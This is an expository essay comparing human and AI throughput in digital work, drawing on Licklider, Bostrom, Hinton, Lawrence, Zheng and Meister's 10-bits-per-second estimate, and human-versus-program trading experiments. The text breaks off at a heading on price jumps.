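# Are people at a disadvantage to AI in digital settings?

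## The claim that people are outmatched in digital settings

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do many kinds of work that used to need a person at a keyboard, such as drafting text, writing and testing code, searching through documents and operating other software. Some of them are agents, which take many steps in a row, such as opening files and running programs, while an ordinary chatbot gives one reply. Both the systems and the work run on computers, and several writers have concluded that people are at a lasting disadvantage in such work.

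The claim is that when a task's materials and results are text, code, data or software, a person working with only their brain, hands and eyes competes badly with an AI system optimised for the task. It does not apply to roofing or nursing. It is also weaker than the claim that AI is more intelligent than people. Someone could judge contracts better than any machine and still lose the business because a machine can review four hundred contracts in the time she takes to review one or two.

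People who make this claim usually name three constraints. The first is embodiment. Human thought happens in a body with muscles, senses, fixed nerve speeds and a single location. A support worker, for example, answers one caller at a time and is slower by late afternoon than she was in the morning. The second is translation overhead, the time and meaning lost when a person turns a thought into input a computer accepts, and turns the output back into something she understands. Someone may know exactly which chart they want and still spend twenty minutes in a spreadsheet's menus trying to make it. The third is the interface constraint, a limit set by the channel between the user and the computer. For example, a person checks a long contract through a window that shows one page at a time, while a program receives the whole file.

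Translation overhead and the interface constraint are easy to confuse, but they have different remedies. A bigger screen or a faster keyboard would ease the interface constraint. It wouldn't make a person less tired, and it would do little about translation overhead, as when someone hunts through menus because she thinks in charts and the spreadsheet takes commands.

All of this concerns throughput, the amount of task-relevant information a person handles per second, and latency, the delay between an event and the person's response. It bears only indirectly on whether the person gets the answer right. So the claim should be strong where volume or speed decides the outcome, and weak where one good answer a week is enough.

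### Whether anyone is unaided

Augmentation is anything that raises what a person can do mentally, and its three main forms are AI help, brain implants and biological enhancements. An "unaugmented" person has none of these and works with ordinary tools such as a keyboard and a screen.

One objection to comparing unaided people with machines is that a person's tools may be part of her mind. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that thinking can extend past the skull to include things in the thinker's surroundings, a view called the extended mind. If they are right, a person without her notes and her search engine is missing part of her mind. People have also always used tools to think, so the comparison would be with a kind of person who has never existed.

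Dror and Harnad (2008), in *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology*, reject the extended mind but accept most of the history behind this objection. They consider language a cognitive technology because it lets a speaker hand part of the work to other people's brains, and they say writing, print and computing extended the same powers. But they deny that the tools become part of the mind. They argue that mental states are felt states, and that a felt state spread over a person and her equipment is about as plausible as the US government having a "distributed migraine headache". A telescope helps people see further, but it does not see. They grant that recalling a word and finding it through Google feel much the same.

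This dispute has little bearing on who wins, because an accountant with a calculator adds at the same speed whether the calculator is part of her mind or only on her desk. The objection does show that what counts as "unaided" is a convention, and that it changes over time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, runs into the same difficulty. People become more capable with better technology, so the standard of human performance keeps changing, and on the most generous reading people could match any machine by first building it. The report therefore fixes a date. To count as superintelligent, a system must, at a minimum, beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years with the technology and culture of 2010. Allowing a person a keyboard and a screen but no AI is a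 similar solution and about as arbitrary, but it is good enough for a comparison that names the tools.

### Licklider's working day

The argument is several decades older than today's AI systems. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described people as "noisy, narrow-band devices" whose nervous systems nonetheless have many channels active at once. Computers were fast and accurate but could perform only one or a few elementary operations at a time. Licklider wanted to couple the two, and he based his case partly on a study of himself.

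J. C. R. Licklider found no time-and-motion study of technical thinking, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs, or instructing an assistant how to plot. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech at different speech-to-noise ratios, but no two experimenters had defined the ratio in the same way. He spent several hours calculating to make the data comparable, and then a few seconds seeing the answer. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he chose what to attempt largely by whether the clerical work was feasible.

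Licklider recorded only his own work, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. He spent hours on preparation and then needed only seconds to think. His record therefore supports the idea that translation overhead is large, but not that human thought is slow. Spreadsheets and plotting programs have since taken over much of this preparation, so today's unaugmented worker already has a good part of what Licklider was asking for.

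Licklider thought that language might be the most serious obstacle. People give one another goals, whereas the computers of 1960 needed every step specified. He imagined a commander who tries to direct a battle by computer. The commander formulates his problem one day and spends the next with a programmer. The following week the computer calculates for 47 seconds and produces a sheet of paper 20 feet long, but the battle is already over. Engineers have since removed much of that obstacle by building language models that accept goals in ordinary prose, but people are no faster than before. He also complained that the usual means of talking to a computer was no better than an electric typewriter, and that has changed less than one might expect.

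Licklider recommended a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while machines did the routine work between decisions. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he guessed that the partnership might last 15 years, or 10, or 500.

### Lists of digital advantages

Later writers took up the part that Licklider had conceded. Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) describes four kinds of advantage that a mind running on a computer would have over a human one: better hardware, the ability to modify itself, easier co-operation (above all with copies of itself) and freedom from human handicaps such as biased reasoning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages in *Superintelligence* (2014), five of hardware and five of software. AI Impacts'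 *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* excerpts the full list. The table in Genewein and colleagues has six: input and output speed, internal processing speed, working memory and memorisation, independence from any particular machine, lossless copying, and high-bandwidth sharing of experience.

Many items on these lists concern minds that nobody has built, such as one that redesigns its own faculties. Speed, working memory, copying and shared experience are the items that matter for a person who competes with an existing system in text or code.

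People often repeat Bostrom's figures for speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs through some two billion cycles, ten million times as many. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, so a signal needs at least eight milliseconds to travel a metre, roughly the distance from head to hand. Light covers 2,500 kilometres in the same time. But these ratios compare components, and a brain has nearly 100 billion neurons working in parallel. Bostrom himself judged in 2014 that the brain's total computing power still compared favourably with that of digital computers. Slow neurons do, however, rule out a long chain of steps in a short time. He reckons that anything the brain does in under a second can use about a hundred sequential operations at most.

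Nor does more hardware turn directly into more speed. Sotala notes that a mind only 10 per cent faster than its rival would gain more than a month over the course of a year. He then brings in Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a fraction *f* of a task can run in parallel, *n* processors speed the task up by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

AI's speed advantage depends a great deal on how much of a job consists of waiting for something or someone outside the computer. Reading four hundred contracts can be split among processors almost perfectly, but waiting for a client to answer an email can't be split at all. If nine tenths of a task can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it about 9.9 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 10 times faster.

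With working memory the contrast is plainer. People can hold four or five chunks of information in mind at a time, on Bostrom's figure, while today's language models can take in several books in seconds, as Genewein and colleagues point out. A lawyer who wonders whether a clause on page 3 contradicts one on page 180 has to remember or turn back. A model with the whole contract in its input has both pages available together. (Whether it detects the contradiction is another matter, and Bostrom warns against comparing human working memory directly with the size of a computer's.)

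Copying is the advantage that people are least able to match. A new worker takes two or three decades to raise and train, whereas a copy of a program costs only the hardware to run it. Sotala accepts that organisations can do more work in parallel by hiring, though hiring doesn't speed up work that has to be done step by step, and organisations become less efficient as they grow because their members have interests of their own.

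Genewein and colleagues chose the items in their table because each grows with computing power. More computing power lets the same system run faster, hold more information, or run in more copies. A person gains little from a faster computer. It can collect and process more data for her, but she still has to take in the results with the same eyes and working memory.

They estimate that the "effective compute" available for AI grows about tenfold a year. They get this figure by multiplying three yearly growth rates and rounding the product, 11.25, down: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. Even if spending stopped growing, they expect the computing cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold over a decade. They caution that each rate is uncertain and that the most capable models may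 need far more computing power than today's. They also leave open whether exponential growth in compute would bring exponential or only linear gains in what AI can do.

### What copies can share

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research did much to establish the neural networks behind current AI, argues that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person because copies of a digital network can share what they learn. Hinton (2023) explains the process in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, and many copies of a digital network can have identical weights. Each copy can learn from different data and compute how its weights should change. The copies then average those changes, so every copy benefits from all the data.

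People cannot do this, because no two brains have the same wiring. A teacher's connection strengths would be useless in a pupil's head, so the pupil has to learn to imitate what the teacher says and does, which Hinton calls "slow and painful". When the teacher dies, whatever she has not passed on is lost. Hinton told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their changes.

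Elsewhere Hinton has compared the copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them learns, and has called the sharing instant. A physicist disputes this in OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* (roughly, "Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"). He writes that the large language models people use do not learn while in service. Developers train them before release and again for the next version. A chatbot that seems to learn from its user is processing the stored conversation again along with the new question, and its weights do not change.

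The objection is sound, but it applies more to the word "instant" than to the mechanism. During training, averaging works as Hinton describes. Once deployed, copies can still draw on common notes and records. This is a more modest kind of sharing, and people do it too, though they read more slowly. Genewein and colleagues add that developers can store the records of many copies and train on them later, but caution that watching someone else's decisions is sometimes not enough to learn how to make them. Someone who competes with such a system today therefore faces many copies with the same very broad training, but not yet copies whose weights improve with every exchange.

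### Lawrence's narrow channel

Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, begins from the same human limitation and takes it somewhere else. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, defines an "embodiment factor", which is an entity's computing power divided by the rate at which it can communicate. His rough figures are these:

| | Computer | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Computes | about 10 billion operations a second | about 10^18 operations a second |
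| Communicates | about 1 billion bits a second | about 100 bits a second |
| Embodiment factor | about 10 | about 10^16 |

The divisions are correct, but the inputs are less certain. The figure for human computing is an estimate of what it would take to simulate a brain, and Lawrence puts a question mark after it. Sotala collects estimates for running a mind on a computer that range from 10^11 to 10^25 operations a second, which would put the human factor between 10^9 and 10^23. Even the lowest factor is a hundred million times the computer's 10, so the contrast holds for any reasonable choice of numbers.

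In his later teaching notes, *R255*, Lawrence converts the ratio into a length of time. He assumes 12 bits a word and 160 words a minute, or about 2,000 bits a minute. That is about 33 bits a second, and one estimate for human behaviour in general is lower, at about 10. In place of the brain he uses a Met Office supercomputer that performs 16 billion billion calculations a second. If each calculation counts as one bit, a speaker would need about 15 billion years to communicate one second of the computer's work, which is the figure he gives.

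The table in the same notes has 5 billion years instead. It also has 15 trillion years for Jean-Dominique Bauby, the magazine editor who wrote a book at two minutes a word after a stroke left him able to move only one eyelid. Bauby's rate was 6 bits a minute, so on the same assumptions his figure should be about 5 trillion. The 5 and the 15 appear to be swapped, and they are still swapped in Lawrence's slides for a talk to the Bedford Skeptics. The slip doesn't affect the argument. A speaker at 2,000 bits a minute would need about 950 years to utter the trillion bits that Hinton's copies exchange, although a bit of weight change and a bit of speech are hardly equivalent.

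Lawrence thinks this narrow channel is the source of what people are good at, although it also seems to support the claim that they are outmatched, and some engineers hope to widen it with brain implants. Because people cannot transfer everything they know to one another, each has to build a model of the world and of other people, then decide which few words are worth saying. He compares the human mind to a Formula 1 engine on bicycle tyres, which needs extraordinary control to use any of its power. His best example is a scene the playwright Beau Willimon described to him. A man comes home to find his partner silent on the sofa. He knows that her mother has been seriously ill, and he goes to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears because she now knows that he knows. Almost no information has passed between them, but it is enough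 because each already has a detailed model of the other.

Computers can exchange data in bulk, so on this account nothing has pushed them to develop such models. Lawrence concludes in the notes that computers are impressive at simulating the weather but poor at predicting moods, and that they cannot understand the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn".

That last conclusion now looks wrong, at least if understanding includes being able to explain what the advertisement implies, which current chatbots do readily. Genewein and colleagues, who present Lawrence's argument alongside their list of advantages, suggest an explanation. Training on human writing seems to give models some grasp of the abstractions that people developed because of the narrow channel. The researchers are unsure whether that grasp is sufficient.

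Another problem is that the computer column of Lawrence's table describes a 2017 desktop machine moving data. If a language model with a trillion connections uses each of them once per word, and a word carries 12 bits, the model does roughly 10^11 calculations for each bit of output. That is closer to Lawrence's figure for a person than to his figure for the desktop. Unlike a person, though, the model can also send files to its copies at network speed.

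Lawrence's argument about where human abilities came from is speculative, as he acknowledges. How it applies to digital work depends on the job. When the job is to move or check a lot of material, a rich model of other people is of little use and the narrow channel is only a disadvantage. The computation behind that channel can help with jobs that depend on working out what a client meant, or which of forty warnings to tell an engineer about first. Experiments, rather than a ratio of bits to operations, are needed to measure how much of an advantage it still gives people over machines trained on a vast amount of human writing.

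## How fast people take in and act on information

Lawrence's figure of 33 bits a second for speech depends on an assumption about how much information a word carries. Psychologists have measured how fast people process information in other ways since the 1950s. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a 2024 review of these studies by the Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, concludes that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, whether people are typing, playing a video game or memorising a pack of cards. According to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Zheng didn't believe the figure at first, so she went through a century of published studies and kept finding it.

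A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In the game Twenty Questions, one player thinks of a thing and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. If the guesser usually wins within twenty questions, the thing must be one of about a million possibilities (2^20), so choosing it takes about 20 bits. The first player chose it in a few seconds, which is a rate of 10 bits a second or less.

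### What counts as a choice

Suppose an observer wants to measure how much a person might do in the next second. He lists the possible actions, estimates the probability *p*(*a*) of each action *a*, and computes the entropy:

H(A) = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*)

The entropy of a person's behaviour is zero for a sleeper who is certain to lie still, and 10 bits for someone equally likely to do any of 1,024 things. But the result depends on how finely the observer measures. Recording a hand's movement in microns instead of centimetres gives many more distinct actions and a higher entropy, even though the person is doing the same thing.

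Zheng and Meister get round this by giving the person a task. When a typist copies a manuscript, pressing a different key is a different action, because it changes the text. Holding a key down for 92 milliseconds instead of 91 changes nothing, so they treat the difference as noise. They then subtract whatever uncertainty the task leaves unexplained:

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

C is the context (the task and everything the person has done so far), and H(A|C) is the uncertainty about A that remains for an observer who knows C. If the typist makes no mistakes, an observer holding the manuscript can predict every keystroke, so H(A|C) is zero and all of the entropy counts as information. Mistakes raise H(A|C) and lower the rate.

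An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or 2 a second. At five characters a word, that is ten keystrokes a second. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each keystroke would carry 4.7 bits, but English is very predictable. Anyone who has read "the typist copied the manuscri" knows what comes next. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that a letter of English carries only about one bit once the reader knows the text before it. The typist's rate is therefore

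2 words a second × 5 characters a word × 1 bit a character = 10 bits a second

In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which is about 10 bits of information because 2^10 is 1,024. Typists seem to depend on the predictability of English, since they slow down sharply when copying random letters.

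The formula describes a very good typist who is copying text. Researchers in Finland analysed 136 million keystrokes from 168,000 volunteers and found an average of 51 words a minute (The New York Times, 2024), or a little over 4 bits a second. Someone drafting a contract clause also has to decide what it should say, and isn't typing for much of that time.

### The spread around ten

Zheng and Meister give figures for a dozen activities, nearly all of which appear below with the calculation behind each.

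| Activity | Where the figure comes from | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits after five minutes' study | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | information in the choice, divided by reaction time | about 5 |
| Tetris, top players | 36 placements for a piece, 3 to 4 pieces a second | about 7 |
| Copy typing | 10 letters a second, 1 bit each | 10 |
| Moving an arm quickly between targets | laboratory tests of up to 20 seconds | 10 to 12 |
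| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 2^65 arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 160 words a minute | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 2^226 orders in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 7 to 9 letters in a glance of 200 to 250 milliseconds | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising drawings of objects | about two objects from a thousand in half a second | 30 to 50 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | syllables a second times information in each | 39 |

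Measured in bits per second, the fastest reading is nine times as quick as memorising digits, but some of that difference comes from how the bits are counted. The study of 17 languages leaves in much of the redundancy that Zheng and Meister remove by allowing one bit a letter, so the gap between speaking (39 bits per second) and listening (13) is weak evidence of a real difference between the two abilities. Lawrence's figure of 33 falls in between because he allows 12 bits a word, while Zheng and Meister allow 5.

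Zheng and Meister's reading range looks too high. They also write that speed readers can triple their rate to 700 words a minute, with some loss of comprehension. That implies a normal rate of about 233 words a minute, or 19 bits a second. At that rate, reading a 10,000-word contract once takes 43 minutes. The paper's Tetris figure of 7 bits a second seems too low because of a calculation error. Choosing among 36 equally likely placements carries 5.2 bits, so placing 3 or 4 pieces a second makes 16 to 21 bits a second. Multiplying 36 by 3.5 before taking the logarithm gives 7.

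Five of the rows (the digits, Tetris, typing, the cube and the cards) describe experts or champions, and most people would be slower at those tasks. The others describe ordinary people or practised laboratory subjects. Other laboratories have found rates both below and above ten bits a second. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) estimates that cognitive control, the selecting and prioritising of information, has a capacity of only 3 to 4 bits a second, based on how accurately people responded to stimuli that varied in uncertainty and viewing time. In *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019), people pressed keys in response to a sequence of stimuli, and each extra bit of surprise slowed them by 32 milliseconds. That would be about 31 bits a second if surprise were the only thing that took time.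 But reaction times also varied with how the sequence was organised, even after allowing for its entropy, so the entropy an experimenter calculates may not be quite what a person processes.

Zheng and Meister think slow fingers don't explain the low rates, and the Rubik's cube is their best evidence. In blindfold competitions, the player studies the cube, covers his eyes and then solves it from memory. Tommy Cherry, who held the record, needed 5.5 seconds to look and a little over 7 to solve. If his hands had been the main obstacle, he should have spent far less time looking than turning. He also had to memorise the cube while looking, so the 5.5 seconds doesn't measure perception alone. Card memorisers, however, must keep the whole order in mind for five minutes before they recall it, and they manage a similar rate.

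### What reaches the eye

All of these rates are far below the rate at which the senses can take in information. A cone, one of the eye's colour-sensitive cells, has a voltage range of about 100 millivolts and noise of about 1 millivolt, so it can signal roughly 100 distinct levels. Its signal can change about 20 times a second. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel gives 20 × log₂(100²), or about 270 bits a second. The six million cones in one eye can therefore transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion and divide it by 10 bits a second to get a "sifting number" of 100 million, which they think may be the largest unexplained number in brain science.

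The exact ratio depends on where one measures, but the gap is very large by all of these estimates. The billion bits a second is the eye's capacity, which it would reach only in good light with rapid changes everywhere in view. Zheng and Meister put the optic nerve at 100 million bits a second or less, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) puts it at about 10 million. *Vision* (2025) compares one megabyte a second leaving the retina with the 40 bits a second that observers can recognise, a ratio of about 200,000.

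A large gap between the information taken in and the information put out isn't in itself a handicap, because machines that recognise pictures have one too. Zheng and Meister mention AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, reducing a picture of 1.2 million bits to a 10-bit label. People are at a disadvantage because they can recognise only a few pictures a second, while a computer can recognise thousands.

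The eye is the first limit on how fast people take in information. Resolution falls off steeply a few degrees from the centre of gaze, although people feel that they see a whole page sharply. A reader looking at one letter can make out only a few letters on either side. So a contract reviewer with a bigger monitor scrolls less but still has to move her eyes along every line.

### One thing at a time

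Zheng and Meister trace much of the gap to a difference between sensory processing and deliberate thought. The retina sends out a million signals at once, and the first visual area of the cortex processes them in about 10,000 parallel modules, whereas deliberate thought appears to handle one thing at a time.

Several kinds of evidence suggest that people consciously process information largely one thing at a time. When two tasks compete for attention, a person can begin the second only after a short delay, which psychologists call the psychological refractory period. *Artificial Stupidity*, a paper on human limits that machines might imitate, lists this delay along with limits on conscious perception and visual memory. At a noisy party, a listener can follow one conversation but not two, although hearing several would be useful and the ear handles many frequencies at once. Chess grandmasters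 also consider candidate moves one by one, even with the clock running.

Zheng and Meister offer an evolutionary explanation for why people follow only one train of thought at a time. The earliest nervous systems probably steered small animals towards food and away from predators. An animal can go in only one direction at a time, so it had no use for a brain that weighed several routes at once. They suggest that human thought reuses this machinery to move through abstract ideas, and so inherited the same limit. They point out that parts of the cerebellum, a brain region best known for controlling movement, are also used for thinking. Memory champions, too, usually learn a list of digits by imagining a walk through a familiar neighbourhood and placing the digits along the route.

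Jiang (2026) notes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that mammals' brains grew several thousandfold as they evolved, yet the rhythms of their electrical activity hardly changed. One proposed reason is that the brain has to keep time with the muscles, which work at much the same speed in large and small mammals. If so, having a body limits how fast people think as well as how fast they type.

None of this tests the evolutionary account, which is easier to illustrate than to check. As Zheng and Meister concede, the account gives a reason for the single track but not a mechanism. A shortage of neurons does not seem to be the cause. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce simple decisions, a fruit fly manages its entire life with fewer than 200,000, and the human prefrontal cortex has enough for 5,000 flies. Zheng and Meister guess that the neurons are busy switching between tasks.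 Making tea takes 45 small subtasks, and a driver who glances from the road to the mirror to the speedometer needs a different 10 bits each time. Nobody has yet run the experiments to test their guess. If they are right, the rate of 10 bits a second doesn't measure people's skill at choosing which 10 bits to attend to.

People who compete with AI systems may be held back more by having only one train of thought at a time than by how slowly they think. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel at 10 bits a second each. A language model also writes one word or piece of a word at a time, but its operator can run a thousand copies on a thousand documents at once.

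### Movement and other omissions

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that Zheng and Meister had ignored the unconscious signals that let people stand, walk and recover from a trip. With those included, he told The New York Times, "you're going to end up with a vastly higher bit rate". In 2025 he and a colleague, Pruszynski, published the objection as a Comment in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, they accept that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but deny that it holds for the unconscious control of movement, which they say occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information.

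A made-up example shows how large the rate becomes once bodily movement counts. Suppose a person has 20 joints that matter, each can be in any of 8 positions, and the positions can change 10 times a second. Body posture alone then carries

20 × log₂(8) × 10 = 600 bits a second

This figure is too high, because joints move together and some positions are much more common than others. But it differs from the typist's 10 bits per second mainly because it measures a different signal. The angle of her elbow makes no difference to the manuscript, so under Zheng and Meister's rule it carries no information. Jiang explains the rule with a Rubik's cube. A skilled solver chooses which face to turn only a few times a second, and the rule counts those choices. It doesn't count the grip, the finger positions or the small corrections by touch, because they all serve a choice already counted.

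Zheng and Meister's definition of signal is reasonable, but it can be used to challenge the general conclusion. When someone stumbles on a staircase and has to avoid falling, her muscular corrections decide the outcome, so they count as signal under this definition. Their collection of tasks includes none of this kind. In the arm-movement tests, the experimenters counted only which target a person reached and how precisely.

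Some evidence also suggests that the rate isn't constant. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Lam and Zénon (2021) argue that earlier researchers found a fixed rate because they used simple tasks with a few separate options. They instead measured how much information people used to correct their errors during continuous tracking, and found that it rose as the task became harder. The claim that people "live at 10 bits/s" is therefore too broad. The measurements support only the narrower claim that people handle between about 3 and 50 bits a second when they choose deliberately among distinct options.

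Zheng and Meister argue that people also absorb little information unconsciously from the images that pass over the retina all day. They cite kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly reorganised itself as a result. The kittens saw orientations within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, and learning that perfectly takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. On this basis, Zheng and Meister estimate that someone who absorbed 10 bits a second, day and night, for a hundred years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. But what kittens learned from striped rooms is weak evidence about everything that a person picks up without noticing, such as a colleague's habits or the feel of a good sentence. The 4 gigabytes is best read as a limit on what a person could memorise deliberately.

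Zheng and Meister also discuss the popular belief in photographic memory. In 1970 two researchers reported a subject who could apparently memorize a pattern of 10,000 random dots after viewing it for two minutes, a rate of nearly 100 bits a second. No supporting reports followed, and memory champions memorize information at far lower rates.

Even for ordinary text, estimates of how much information people handle depend heavily on how bits are counted. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives 1.0 to 1.5 bits per letter of English. At that rate, an expert typist typing 10 letters a second produces 10 to 15 bits a second. The estimate rises to 47 if the predictability of English is ignored, and to 80 if each letter is counted as the eight bits computers commonly use to store a character. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) also counts eight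 bits per character, and estimates that language at 4 words a second, with six characters per word, carries about 190 bits a second. At one bit per character, the same words would carry 24. A comparison between a person and a machine is therefore useful only if it counts bits the same way for both.

Sauerbrei's objection probably doesn't help the person at a desk much. Her balance and grip may involve a great deal of computation, but a keyboard transmits only which keys she presses. Drawing tablets and games that reward a steady mouse hand transmit more of it. Sauerbrei himself called the argument for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Most office work consists of such tasks.

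### The typing formula for a language model

The same formula applies to language models. Suppose a model produces 60 words a second. This is an assumed round figure, and real speeds vary with the model and hardware. At 5 characters a word and 1 bit a character, the model produces 300 bits a second, which is 30 times the rate of the expert typist and about 70 times that of the average volunteer in the Finnish study. A hundred copies working on separate documents would produce 30,000 bits a second. Even a model ten times slower would write faster than any typist.

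From differences of this kind, Zheng and Meister conclude that machines will clearly excel at any task people now do, simply because computing power doubles every two years. They note that when programs play people in StarCraft tournaments, organisers limit the programs to action rates that people can sustain. They expect engineers to rebuild roads one day for vehicles with a cognitive speed of thousands of bits a second, and they advise people to keep out of such places, as snails should keep off the motorway. They also predict that a brain implant would leave Elon Musk communicating at about 10 bits a second.

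But the prediction about "any task" doesn't follow from the measurements, because they concern speed, and a faster system may make poor choices sooner. When the task is to compose something, the formula doesn't measure quality at all. A copy typist's keystrokes can be checked against a manuscript, but a model summarising a contract has no such text to match, so the formula gives a wrong summary as many bits as a correct one of the same length. The formula also rewards padding, since a model that uses 600 words where 60 would do scores ten times as high, although the longer summary is worse for the lawyer who receives it.

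Somebody may also have to read the result. At 233 words a minute, a person needs more than two and a half minutes to read what this model writes in ten seconds. If a lawyer must approve every summary before it goes to the client, her reading speed limits how fast the work can move. That limit disappears if the summaries go straight into another program that files each contract or flags it for renewal.

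## Electronic markets that move faster than traders can react

Human reading speed stops mattering when nobody has to read the output, which happened in financial markets before most other digital work. For hundreds of years people traded with each other face to face, and later by telephone. Traders now send most of their orders to computerised exchanges, where programs also buy and sell without human approval. *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments* (Cartlidge and Cliff, 2018) cites estimates that such programs start between 30 and 70 per cent of all trades in the main American and European share markets.

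Most large exchanges run a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers can name prices at any moment. A buyer's price is a bid and a seller's price is an ask. The exchange keeps unaccepted bids and asks in an order book, with the best of each at the top. Suppose the best bid for a share is £10.00 and the best ask is £10.02. A trader who wants the share now pays £10.02, and that ask disappears from the book. A patient trader can bid £10.01 and wait for a seller to accept.

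A race begins when something changes the value of a share. If news makes the share worth £10.10, an existing offer to sell at £10.02 is out of date, and whoever buys at that price makes 8 pence. The seller tries to cancel the offer while other traders try to accept it, and the exchange acts on whichever message arrives first. Economists call this latency arbitrage. Winning takes very little judgement, because everyone in the race agrees that £10.02 is too low.

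### The IBM auction

In *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction* (2001), Das, Hanson and colleagues at IBM let people and programs trade in the same auction for the first time. They used a type of laboratory market that the economist Vernon Smith had developed in the 1960s. The experimenters give each trader a private limit price, the most a buyer may pay or the least a seller may accept. Traders keep the difference between their limit and the price they trade at, so a buyer with a limit of £2.00 who pays £1.80 earns 20 pence. Smith had found that small groups of inexperienced people soon collect almost all the profit available in such a market.

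Each IBM program used one of two pricing rules. The computer scientist Dave Cliff wrote one of them, Zero-Intelligence Plus (ZIP), to find out how little intelligence traders need for a market to behave as it does with human traders. A ZIP seller adds a margin to its limit price, so it asks $2.20 if its limit is $2.00 and its margin is 10 per cent. It raises the margin when others sell for more, and lowers it when its price looks too high to attract a buyer.

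The other rule, MGD, uses recent bids, asks and trades to estimate how likely someone is to accept each possible price, and multiplies that probability by the profit. Suppose a seller with a limit of £2.00 has a 50 per cent chance of selling at £2.20 and a 90 per cent chance at £2.12. The higher price gives an average profit of 10 pence and the lower one 10.8 pence, so the program asks for £2.12.

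Both rules are simple enough that a computer can apply them far faster than a person could follow, so the IBM team made the programs sleep between actions (De Luca, Szostek, Cliff and colleagues, 2011, *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems*). Fast programs slept for about one second and woke early for any offer or trade, while slow programs slept for about five seconds and woke early only for a trade. The team ran the experiment six times with equal numbers of people and programs, using fast MGD four times, fast ZIP once and slow ZIP once.

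The programs earned more than the people all six times. On average the programs made 10,381 in the experiment's currency and the people 7,358, which gave the programs 58.5 per cent of the gains. The people earned 87.6 per cent of what they would have made if every trade had taken place at the equilibrium price, where supply equals demand, and the programs earned 102.6 per cent. A group can pass 100 per cent only by getting better prices than the equilibrium, at the expense of whoever trades with it. Prices in the mixed market also stayed far from equilibrium, which surprised the researchers because markets made up only of people or only of programs had settled reliably.

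The slow ZIP programs also beat people, though they often waited five seconds before acting, so speed is probably not the whole explanation. *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction, Redux* (De Luca and Cliff, 2011) provides better evidence from four mixed markets at the University of Bristol, each with six people and six programs whose timers were set to one second. In two of the markets the programs used ZIP, and they earned 5 and 11 per cent more than the people. In the other two they used GDX, a descendant of MGD that also weighs selling a unit now against selling it later, and they earned 36 and 35 per cent more. Because the timer was the same in all four markets, reaction speed can't explain why GDX did so much better than ZIP.

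People also had more to do before each trade. In the Bristol software, a buyer double-clicks an assignment, sets a price and quantity in a window, and presses a button, while the order book keeps changing. A program recalculates its price whenever something happens and sends it without a window or a mouse. Some of the programs' advantage therefore probably came from the time people needed to enter their decisions through the interface, which they would need even with perfect reflexes.

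Four sessions is a small sample, and the participants had no professional trading experience and less than half an hour of instruction. *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems* reports that Grossklags and Schmidt, who ran 18 sessions of a different mixed market, cautioned that results vary a great deal between sessions. Professional traders might have done better, but the direction of the result was the same in all ten sessions that the IBM and Bristol teams ran.

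### Price jumps that end before anyone reacts

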